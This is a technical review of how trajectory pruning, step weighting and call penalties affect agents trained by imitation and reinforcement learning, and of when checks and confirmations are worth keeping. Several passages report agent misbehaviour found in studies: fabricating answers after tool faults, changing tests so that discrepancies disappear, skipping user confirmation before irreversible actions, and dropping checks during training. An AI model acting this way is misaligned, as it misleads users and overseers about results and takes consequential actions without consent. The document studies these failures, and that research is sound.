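A search agent's steps are easier to score when the developer knows the answer. In *ABSeeker* (Lu, Ye and colleagues, 2026), a language model works backwards from the correct answer, searching the web for facts that connect it to the question. These facts become a list of clues, and a second prompt scores each step of a trajectory against that list. Each step's score starts at 1 and stays between 0 and 2.

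| What the step does | Change to its score |
| --- | --- |
| Finds or verifies a correct clue | +0.8 |
| Rules out a wrong candidate | +0.4 |
| Wrongly dismisses a correct clue | −0.8 |
| Submits the correct answer | +1.0 |
| Submits a wrong answer | −1.0 |

A sigmoid, an S-shaped curve, turns the score r into a weight for fine-tuning:

w = 2σ(2(r − 1)), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x))

In one example, the correct answer is the skincare brand CeraVe. At step 22, the agent finds that ceramides are the relevant ingredient and links them to the brand. This step scores 1.8 and gets a weight of 1.66. At step 56, the agent abandons its evidence for CeraVe and returns to a wrong candidate. This step scores 0.2 and gets a weight of 0.34. At step 64, the agent submits a wrong answer, and the step scores 0 and gets a weight of 0.24. Because even the worst steps have positive weights, the student imitates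 them a little.

Lu and colleagues say that their method suppresses redundant actions, but their scoring rules don't deduct points for redundancy. A repeated search that finds nothing scores 1, so it gets a weight of 1, as in ordinary fine-tuning. A repeated search that returns a correct clue may earn the bonus for verifying a clue and get a weight of 1.66. Only about 4% of the steps in successful trajectories scored below 1, whereas Ye and colleagues' judge rated most calls on GAIA as removable. The agents and tasks differ, but the gap suggests that the scoring rules mainly penalize errors, not wasted steps.

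Lu and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3.5-4B on 8,500 trajectories, 3,000 of which ended in a wrong answer. They then continued training with GRPO, using the step scores as rewards instead of the outcome. The table shows accuracy on BrowseComp (a set of difficult web-research questions), its Chinese counterpart, two versions of the research benchmark xbench, and the text-only part of GAIA.

| Training | BrowseComp | Chinese version | xbench-2505 | xbench-2510 | GAIA |
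| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 28.5% | 30.4% | 73.0% | 27.0% | 66.0% |
| Weighted fine-tuning | 30.8% | 31.8% | 72.0% | 35.0% | 72.8% |
| Then ordinary GRPO | 33.5% | 36.3% | 75.0% | 41.0% | 77.7% |
| Then GRPO with step scores | 37.3% | 39.1% | 77.0% | 46.0% | 81.6% |

The weighted student did better than the ordinary student on four of the five benchmarks. Lu and colleagues don't say whether the ordinary student trained on the same 8,500 trajectories or only on the successful ones. If it trained on all of them, it trained on 3,000 wrong final answers at full weight. In that case, masking those answers out of the loss might have given much of the gain.

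The two reinforcement-learning runs make a cleaner comparison because both started from the same weighted student. Step scores beat ordinary GRPO on all five benchmarks, but the agent trained with them also took more turns, possibly because it can earn a bonus each time it verifies a clue. Longer searches may well be better, so the result is good evidence that step scores improve accuracy, but not that they remove useless steps.

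### Masking within reinforcement learning

Masking has a different effect in reinforcement learning. Under ordinary GRPO, successes raise a useless step's probability and failures lower it, and these changes cancel on average. If the developer masks the step only in successful attempts, failures still lower its probability, so the step becomes rarer.

Gao, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-MeM*, use a mask of this kind. They train coding agents to compress their own histories with a tool that replaces a chosen span of steps with a summary. For each token in an attempt, a mask m is either 1 or 0, and the attempt contributes:

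(1/M) × Σ m × (the usual GRPO term for that token)

M is the number of unmasked tokens. In successful attempts, Gao and colleagues set m to 0 for calls with an invalid format or invalid arguments, for repetitive content, and for poor uses of the compression tool. Poor uses include summaries that remove more than 80% of the selected text, which may have lost something important, and summaries that remove less than 20%, which save too little. They apply similar masks when fine-tuning the model before reinforcement learning.

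Suppose four of eight attempts succeed, and two successes and two failures each contain one malformed call. Without the mask, the malformed calls in the successes score +1 and those in the failures score −1. The mask removes only the positive scores. However, when a failed attempt ran out of context without using the compression tool, Gao and colleagues penalize only the last steps. The mask may not apply to a valid call that opens the same file a second time, because its rules mostly cover malformed or degenerate output.

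Reinforcement learning raised the larger model's score on SWE-bench Verified from 58.8% to 60.2% and the smaller model's from 41.6% to 43.4%. The method also beat ordinary GRPO at both sizes. But Gao and colleagues also changed how they average the loss across long and short attempts, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the mask.

The trained agent averaged 77.0 steps, 23.5% more than the base model working without compression, so the whole method didn't shorten runs, whatever effect the mask had on malformed calls. The agent still used 5.3% fewer tokens because it had less text to reread.

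### Declaring what each tool changes

A developer can sometimes use what the tools do to identify useless steps, instead of asking a judge. Kovalenko and Redchych (2026), in *Small Agents Should Know What Their Tools Do*, built a simulated office in which each tool has a declaration of what it reads, what it writes and whether its effects can be undone. For example, a tool that looks up calendar events is declared as reading all events, while one that moves a meeting is declared as reading and writing that event.

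A program uses these declarations to shorten a wasteful trajectory, much as a compiler removes unnecessary instructions from code:

1. It removes a calculation whose result the agent already has, such as converting a date that the user gave in full.
2. It removes a read that repeats an earlier one with no relevant write in between, or that returns nothing new.
3. It removes a read whose result no later call or answer uses.
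4. It merges several single-item calls into one batch call.
5. Where the agent can make several calls in one turn, it packs independent calls together.

The program accepts a change only if replaying the shorter trajectory gives the same final state and no new errors, so it never simply deletes a write.

Similar declarations could handle the `parse_date` case, which fixed-action replay could not. The agent opens `dates.py` twice with no write in between, so the program would remove the second read. It would keep the first because the edit uses text from it. The program would also remove the test run, unless the final message reported the result. Such declarations are hard to write for shell commands, which coding agents often use, because a command that runs a project's own script could read or write almost anything.

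The program reduced every wasteful trajectory to the same number of calls as the best plan, cutting the average on the test tasks from 4.52 to 2.11. But Kovalenko and Redchych had generated those trajectories from scripts with particular kinds of waste, and the program looks for those kinds. Real agents may waste calls in ways it doesn't look for.

Kovalenko and Redchych then fine-tuned Qwen3-4B on efficient trajectories from the simulated office, mixed with public examples of tool use. Success on the office tasks rose from 53% to 99%, and the student made no more calls than the best plan required. Most of the other studies don't count excess calls directly like this. But they didn't train a student on the wasteful versions of the same trajectories, so we can't tell how much of the efficiency came from removing the waste and how much from learning the tasks.

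Their best-controlled experiment asked whether a student also needs examples of what not to do. They paired good actions with bad ones at the same point in a trajectory, such as an efficient call and an unnecessary one, and trained the student against the bad action. One of the methods, unlikelihood training, adds this loss for each token of the bad action:

−log(1 − p)

Here p is the probability the student assigns to the token. The loss is 0.92 when p is 0.6 and 0.11 when p is 0.1. A control student continued ordinary fine-tuning for the same 300 updates.

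None of the three methods beat the control on any held-out set of tasks. One likely reason is that the efficient trajectories contained none of the scripted waste, so the student had little left to unlearn. The methods might help more with a student that starts with a strong habit. Someone who compared the student only before and after the extra training could have credited the bad examples with gains that came from ordinary fine-tuning.

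### Choosing shorter attempts

A developer without declarations can still prefer short attempts. When Peng and colleagues trained an agent to use a web browser, they had the teacher attempt each task four times and kept only the shortest successful attempt. They reasoned that shorter trajectories are usually cleaner and contain less recovery from mistakes.

Keeping only the shortest successful attempt can remove a useless step that outcome filtering would keep. Suppose a teacher reopens a file in 60% of its attempts, and all four attempts at a task succeed and are otherwise the same length. The shortest attempt contains the extra step only if all four do, which happens 13% of the time (0.6⁴). But if the teacher reopens the file in 95% of attempts, the shortest one still contains the step 81% of the time.

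Weighting whole trajectories by length is a weaker version of the same idea. Suppose 60 trajectories with the extra opening have seven steps each and 40 without it have six. If each trajectory's weight is one divided by its length, the habit's share of the training weight falls only from 60% to 56%. Every step in a trajectory gets the same weight, so this method reduces the weight of the edit that fixed the bug as much as that of the useless opening.

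Both methods can also favour lucky attempts. An attempt may be short because the agent guessed the right file without searching, and a student that copies such attempts may learn to guess.

Some evidence suggests that shorter records help. In the P2T experiments, the student trained on the shortest of four passing attempts solved more issues than the one trained on ordinary passing trajectories. But making four attempts probably also produced successes on more issues, so the gain may not come from length alone.

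### Efficient steps with the wrong trigger

All these methods address effect errors, so a student can learn an efficient sequence and still depend on the wrong cue to start it.

Peng and colleagues show that this dependence can be strong. They collected 12,000 successful trajectories in each of two scaffolds, Mini-SWE-Agent and OpenHands, and trained one student on each set, using the same teacher, source of issues and training procedure.

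| Scaffold in the training records | Issues solved in Mini-SWE-Agent | Issues solved in OpenHands |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Mini-SWE-Agent | 57.9% | 19.0% |
| OpenHands | 28.0% | 53.5% |

Both students had learned to fix bugs, but much of that ability depended on the format of the tools and their output. A later student, trained on far more data with records from both scaffolds, solved 64.3% in Mini-SWE-Agent and 62.1% in OpenHands. It solved 45.0% in a third scaffold absent from its training data. Training on more than one scaffold therefore seems to help, though the extra data may explain part of the improvement.

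Kovalenko and Redchych found the same problem with a good habit, asking the user to confirm irreversible actions. Before training, Qwen3-4B took 94 irreversible actions without confirmation in 498 office tasks. After fine-tuning, it took none. But in an online shop with unfamiliar tools, the fine-tuned model lost much of the habit, apparently because it had linked asking for confirmation to the names of the office tools. Adding each tool's effects to its description and renaming the office tools in a third of the simulated trajectories only slightly changed how often the model asked for confirmation in the shop.

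The same dependence could explain a result in *SWE-MeM*. When Gao and colleagues removed the compression tool from their smaller agent and gave it a context eight times as long, its score fell from 43.4% to 37.6%. They conclude that compression gives the agent a cleaner context. The score may also have fallen because the agent had learned to rely on the tool during training.

### Putting a price on calls

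Reinforcement learning can discourage calls without identifying the useless ones. In the simplest version, an attempt with k calls earns:

R = S − λk

The reward is S minus a penalty λ for each call, where S is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. With λ at 0.1, three searches subtract 0.3. If they raise the chance of a correct answer from 20% to 60%, the agent does better by searching. If they raise it only to 40%, the agent gets a higher average reward by guessing, even though searching would double its accuracy. The penalty therefore removes calls that add less to the expected reward than they subtract, including some that make a correct answer more likely.

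GRPO can make this worse, because it subtracts the group's mean reward from each reward and divides the result by the spread of rewards in the group. Suppose all eight attempts at a hard question fail, and each call carries a penalty of 0.1. Four attempts made no calls and earn 0, while the other four made four calls each and earn −0.4. GRPO turns these rewards into scores of +1 and −1. With a penalty of 0.001, the rewards are 0 and −0.004, but the scores are still +1 and −1. Lowering the penalty therefore doesn't weaken the training pressure against calls in such a group.

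The agent can therefore learn to stop calling tools on the questions it finds hardest, which may be where it needs them most. Once it makes no calls, no attempt in the group can show that a call would have helped, so nothing reverses the drift.

A developer can avoid rewarding cheap failures by multiplying instead of subtracting:

R = S × f(k)

The factor f(k) is 1 with no calls and falls as the number of calls rises. All wrong answers now earn zero, so a group of failures doesn't push the policy toward more or fewer calls. Guessing can still earn more than searching. If three searches give a 60% chance of success but halve the reward, searching earns 0.30 on average, while a guess that is right 35% of the time earns 0.35.

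Penalizing only unnecessary calls, as Yang and colleagues did with a judge, avoids this trade-off if the judge is right. Otherwise, the developer has to check which calls disappeared. Ye and colleagues' results with CARE-PO allow a rough check. Their judge rated 39% of the 9-billion-parameter model's calls as necessary before training, but only 21% of the calls that training eliminated. Training therefore seems to have removed unnecessary calls more often than necessary ones. Because the comparison is with the same model before training, it doesn't separate the effect of the penalty from the effect of further training.

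### Imitating refusals

An agent can also learn to stop calling tools from the records it imitates. Kovalenko and Redchych trained their first student model on about 21,000 examples, including public tool-use conversations in which an assistant says that it has no suitable tool. Fine-tuning reduced the model's accuracy from 88.0% to 31.4% on the non-live part of the Berkeley Function-Calling Leaderboard, for which the benchmark's creators wrote the requests.

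They then removed 1,751 conversations with these stock refusals and limited how many others began without a call. A student trained on the cleaned set, which had almost the same number of examples, scored 84.8%. The amount of training was the same, so the refusals and the other conversations without calls must have caused most of the damage. The damage did not show up in the simulated office, where both students completed at least 99% of the tasks.

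Cleaning the data can leave an agent with too few examples of declining, and it may then call a tool that doesn't fit. Kovalenko and Redchych added office tasks in which the necessary tool was missing, but this didn't teach the student to decline off-topic requests. They got better results with 1,500 public requests whose tools were on the right subject but couldn't do the job. A student trained on these matched the original model at recognising when no tool fits, but became less reliable at asking for confirmation. Each set of examples taught the student to decline in response to the cue in those examples.

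### Paying for checks

A reward can also encourage an agent to take more steps. Peng and colleagues had a judge score each coding attempt on seven qualities, one about the fix and six about the agent's own checks, such as whether its tests reproduced the reported bug. The checks carried 85% of the weight. The judge could see the official fix and the names of the hidden tests when assessing whether the agent's tests were relevant.

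With this reward, Qwen3.5-35B-A3B solved 69.7% of the issues in SWE-bench Verified, averaged over three runs. An agent rewarded only for the outcome, and trained on groups that balanced successes and failures, solved 69.1%, or about three fewer issues. The judge's average score also rose during training, so the agent learned to check its work in the way that was rewarded. The reward gives credit for a relevant test even when the patch was already correct and the test was therefore superfluous in that attempt.

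## When is an apparently useless step worth keeping?

Running a test on a correct patch changes nothing, but the agent has no confirmation that the patch is correct until it runs the test. The value of the habit therefore depends on every attempt in which the agent would run the test, including those where the test fails.

### A test that matters in one task out of ten

Suppose an agent attempts 1,000 tasks and always tests its patch before submitting. The patch is already correct in 900 tasks. In the other 100, the test reveals an error and the agent fixes it, so it solves all 1,000.

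Under fixed-action replay, the test appears deletable in every task because the recording still contains the fix. But when the test is blocked and the agent's continuation is resampled, the agent submits a faulty patch in about 100 tasks, so the test is necessary in those tasks.

A developer who trusts the second result deletes the test from 900 trajectories and fine-tunes a student on the edited records. After writing a patch, the student may be unable to tell whether it is faulty. The edited records include a test after 10% of patches, so the student tests 10% of the time. If it makes errors as often as its teacher, it tests 10 of its 100 faulty patches and solves 910 tasks.

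| Records the student imitates | How often it tests | Tasks solved |
| --- | --- | --- |
| All 1,000 trajectories, unedited | 100% | 1,000 |
| Test kept only where resampling found it necessary | 10% | 910 |
| Test deleted everywhere | 0% | about 900 |
| Only the 900 trajectories in which the test passed | 100% | about 900 |

The last two rows assume that the student gains nothing from copying fixes without a reason and doesn't respond to a failed test if it has never seen one.

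Each of the 900 deletions was correct for its own attempt. But the developer already knew the test result when making them, and the student has to decide before the result is available. In Schulte and Poupart's terms, the developer was answering a hindsight query, while the student has to answer a what-if query.

Pruning does less harm if the student can recognise risky patches. Suppose all 100 errors fall among 200 tasks that involve dates. The edited records then contain a test in half of the date tasks and in none of the others, so the student tests half of its date patches and solves 950 tasks. Testing all 200 would solve every task with a fifth of the original tests. A student that imitates these records tests as often as errors occur, while the best rule is to test whenever:

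p × r × B > c

Testing a patch is worthwhile when prB > c, where p is the chance that the patch is wrong, r is the chance that testing a wrong patch leads to a successful repair, B is the value of a solved task and c is the cost of the test. If p is 0.1 and r is 1, testing is worthwhile when c is less than a tenth of B.

Sun and colleagues trained a classifier on models' internal activity, and their results suggest that models may have some of the information needed to apply this rule. But the classifier was run on questions before the model began to answer, and spotting an error in a patch the model has just written may be harder.

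### Searches, confirmations and repairs

Deleting failed searches from the training records can also remove examples of what to do after a search fails. Suppose a document is equally likely to be in either of two archives. If the developer deletes every search that found nothing, the teacher appears to pick the right archive each time. A student trained on these records picks an archive at random, and if the document isn't there, it has no example of trying the other one.

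When an action is irreversible, the benefit B can be large enough to justify a check that almost never changes anything. If customers turn down one proposed refund in 50, asking first makes no difference to the other 49. Kovalenko and Redchych's simulated office counts any irreversible action without a confirmed proposal as a failure, and the program that shortens trajectories never moves such an action ahead of the confirmation. The question therefore stays in the records however often the user agrees.

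Deleting a mistake shortens the trajectory but leaves no repair for the student to learn from. Masking the mistake instead lets the student learn the repair without learning to make the mistake.

### Learning to experiment from someone else's experiments

Keeping such steps helps only if a student can learn what they are for. *Passive learning of active causal strategies in agents and language models* (Lampinen, Chan and colleagues, 2023) shows that behaviour cloning can teach this under favourable conditions.

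In the simplest experiment, five variables, A to E, influence one another in a pattern that changes with every episode. The expert first sets each variable in turn and watches what happens to the others. It then receives a goal, such as making E as large as possible, and chooses the best intervention based on what it has learned. The student learns to imitate recordings of the expert's actions and then acts in new episodes by itself.

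Lampinen and colleagues left out of the training records every pattern in which D influences E, even indirectly, then tested the student on patterns in which D was the strongest influence on E. The student still earned close to the best possible reward. Its choices matched the expert's more closely than they matched simpler rules, such as repeating the experiment that had given E its highest value. In a version with ten variables, five of them marked as relevant, it also learned to experiment only on the relevant ones, including in combinations it had never seen.

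The student can easily copy the experiments because they follow a fixed order. Once their results are in the history, the student has all the information the expert used. The self-delusion that Ortega and colleagues describe needn't arise here, because the expert started with no information that its choice of experiments could reveal.

The expert's last action achieves the goal by itself, so fixed-action replay would delete all five of these experiments. If a developer kept only the experiment on the variable that turned out to matter, the expert would seem to have known in advance which variable to test.

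The conditions were favourable, with a near-optimal expert, an unlimited supply of new demonstrations and few variables. Lampinen and colleagues cite an earlier study by Kosoy and colleagues in which behaviour cloning did poorly at a related task. In their own harder environment, where the agent had to work out which property of an object earned a reward, students learned less readily unless they also learned to predict written explanations of each result. Chinchilla, a language model trained only to predict text, could apply the same strategy to a property that had never been the correct one in its four worked examples, but only when those examples included explanations or reasoning.

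### Does the agent act differently when the check fails?

A student can also copy a check without learning to use its result. In Lampinen and colleagues' records, the results varied and the expert's next action depended on them, so the student had to use the results to predict that action well. But if every test passes in a set of coding trajectories, the next action is always to submit, and a student can predict that perfectly without reading the test output.

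This suggests a practical test. The experimenter stops the agent just after a check, makes the check fail in some copies of the run and pass in others, and lets the agent continue. The quantity of interest is:

P(agent revises its work | do(check fails)) − P(agent revises its work | do(check passes))

If changing the check's result makes no difference to the agent's work, the developer can remove the check or teach the agent to respond to it. If it makes a large difference, deleting the check because it usually passes would be a mistake, unless the repairs it leads to aren't worth the effort of running it. A result can also be a printed value. Chen and colleagues, in their study of tests written by coding agents, point out that printed values help an agent understand the program, so the experimenter may need to change those too.

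*AgentCheck* (2026) describes software for such experiments, which alters one tool response and labels whether the agent detected the failure, recovered from it or passed it on. *ReplayRCA* (2026) includes the control that such experiments need by also replaying the agent's original action through the same restoration procedure.

The failure should be real where possible. If the experimenter reports an error in a correct patch, a careful agent may investigate, find nothing wrong and rightly leave the patch alone. *SSCBench* (2026) raises the related concern that two runs can have the same injected fault and the same outcome even if later tool calls revealed the truth in only one of them. The wording of the failure report also matters. In *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (2026), telling a coding agent once which tests had failed worked as well as about three rounds of insisting only that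 something was wrong.

In *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate*, Kaynar, Yan and Kingsford (2026) injected faults into the tools of four agents they had not trained. Over 2,100 runs, the agents reached the correct answer in 19–68% of cases, depending on the model, and confidently gave a wrong one in 6–26%.

The agents' responses depended heavily on how visible the fault was. When the system denied permission to read a file, 78.1% of runs ended with the agent reporting a failure or giving no answer, and 15.3% ended in a fabricated answer. When a tool returned partial data that looked complete, 38.3% of runs ended in a fabricated answer. In one case, an agent added up half the rows of a table and reported total revenue of 32,000, when the true figure was 48,750. Counting the rows first might have exposed the problem, though the count would have been unnecessary in every run with a complete table.

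This fault returned partial data every time, so repeating the read would not have helped. The kind of check therefore matters as much as the number. Agents fabricated answers 8.3 percentage points more often when they had to act without writing out their reasoning, which suggests that some steps that look like only deliberation also help prevent bad results.

An agent can also respond to a failed check in the wrong way. *Scientific Coding with Large Language Models* (2026) examines 249 failed submissions of engineering simulations written by agents. In 30 of them (12.0%), the agent dealt with a discrepancy by changing the test or its reading of the result. In another 15, the agent changed the program after testing and submitted it without retesting. The figures cover only failures, so they don't measure how common these behaviors are overall.

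### Teaching the response as well as the check

Luo, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Can Terminal Agents Trust Their Own Verification?*, measured each stage of checking in ten command-line agents. They used LLM judges to identify when each agent first had a complete solution and to classify what the agent concluded from its own checks. They then rebuilt that solution in a fresh environment and ran the official tests on it.

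The agents checked their solutions 99.5% of the time. They detected 61.4% of the wrong solutions and repaired 49.4% of the errors they detected. Multiplying the detection and repair averages gives an r of about 0.30. In the earlier example, always testing would then solve about 930 tasks and testing 10% of the time would solve about 903, so the habit would help much less than it first appeared to.

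Checking a complete solution can still be useful. Accuracy rose by an average of 25.4 percentage points between the first complete solution and the final one. Lin and colleagues found a much smaller drop in performance when they banned agents from running code on GitHub issues. The tasks differ, and the two figures measure different things. An agent that can't check its work may take more care over its first version, so the 25.4-point gain probably overstates what checking adds.

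Luo and colleagues then asked how to teach better checking by imitation. In ordinary fine-tuning on a teacher's full trajectories, the student sees how to check the teacher's solutions, whose errors differ from the student's own. In their alternative, the student writes a complete solution, which the teacher then checks and repairs. The student trains only on the teacher's part, and only when the trajectory ends in success. The table compares the two methods on the same training tasks.

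| Student | Test set | Before training | Full teacher trajectories | Teacher continues the student's work |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3.5-9B | TerminalBench 2.1 | 26.6% | 27.7% | 36.3% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | TerminalBench 2.1 | 46.4% | 55.1% | 63.3% |
| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | TerminalBench 2.1 | 38.2% | 45.3% | 49.8% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | SWE-bench Verified | 62.0% | 36.1% | 59.8% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | SWE-bench Verified | 70.5% | 64.1% | 72.7% |
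| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | SWE-bench Verified | 65.7% | 53.5% | 70.0% |

The full trajectories also trained the student on the teacher's way of reaching a first solution, so the table doesn't isolate the effect of checking. A further experiment with the 9B model comes closer to isolating it. In every condition, the teacher continued a piece of unfinished work, and the student trained only on the continuation. The student solved 33.3% of tasks when the unfinished work was its own and 29.2% when it was the teacher's. As with DAgger, training on situations the student had reached helped.

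Better checking didn't require more steps. On tasks that all the methods solved at least once, the students trained on their own solutions made 1.5–17.1% fewer tool calls than before training, although they wrote more text per turn.

### Do shorter records make agents careless?

Researchers have fine-tuned student models on pruned trajectories in several experiments, with mixed results. In *WebClipper*, Wang, Xie and colleagues (2026) pruned a web-research agent's own trajectories in two ways. In the coarse version, a language model deleted the steps it judged redundant. In the other, a program traced which information each action used and removed actions that contributed nothing to the answer. A model then rewrote the reasoning wherever a deletion left a gap.

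| Training | Accuracy on BrowseComp | Average tool-call rounds |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Original agent | 41.0% | 63.7 |
| Coarse pruning | 22.0% | 37.1 |
| Pruning by information use | 42.7% | 56.5 |
| The same, plus trajectories with nothing to prune | 46.7% | 60.4 |

The agent trained on coarsely pruned records searched much less and failed much more, which is consistent with it having learned to give up too early. More careful pruning also removed dead ends but didn't cause these problems. Adding long trajectories in which every step had been useful raised accuracy further, but it also increased the amount of training data.

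Such losses may have causes other than carelessness. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Dependency-Aware Trajectory Refinement for Efficient Multi-Turn Agent Fine-Tuning*, also had a language model delete seemingly redundant rounds from the records of an agent that answers questions about images. A student trained on the shortened records averaged 44.3% accuracy, compared with 48.4% for one trained on the full records. It also exchanged more messages per question (27.3 against 23.9), so it had not simply learned to stop early. Chen and colleagues attribute the drop to answers that still cited facts from deleted rounds, which they say taught the student to invent sources. When they removed only rounds whose results were never used later, accuracy rose to 50.0%.

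That milder pruning could also remove checks that only confirmed a fact, and it did no visible harm on these benchmarks. *AgentCPM-Report* (2026) reports that cutting a report-writing teacher's trajectories at its best draft raised the overall score slightly, from 45.8 to 46.7. *JET* (2026) proposes a more cautious way to choose the cut. It has the agent answer several times after every step, ends the trajectory at the earliest step where the answers score best, and adds a written reason for stopping. The student can then learn to stop when it has enough information, which it can judge from its own context.

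None of these results includes a count of checks before and after pruning. The closest evidence on care comes from Kovalenko and Redchych, whose student models imitated trajectories with the fewest possible calls. In the unfamiliar online shop, the original model took 7 irreversible actions without confirmation in 547 tasks, while two students trained on such trajectories took 24 and 37. Success at changing a delivery address fell from 88% to between 38% and 45% because the students did not read the order first.

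The efficient records contained both confirmations and the reads needed before a change, so the developers had not pruned these steps. The students may have tied the steps to the names of the office tools, or they may have learned to make fewer calls in general. These explanations are hard to separate without a student trained on wasteful trajectories. The simulated user agreed to every proposal, so the experiment couldn't show whether a student that did ask for confirmation would have respected a refusal.

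Agents can also stop running checks during reinforcement learning, even when no one has edited the records. In *Training the Whole Agent, Not Just the Model* (2026), a coding agent trained with GRPO ran tests 2.87 times per attempt early in the first pass through the training tasks and 1.58 times early in the second. In two other training setups, the number fell by 44% and 57%. Each setup was run only once, and the counts don't show whether the agents dropped checks that would have found nothing or ones that would have caught an error.
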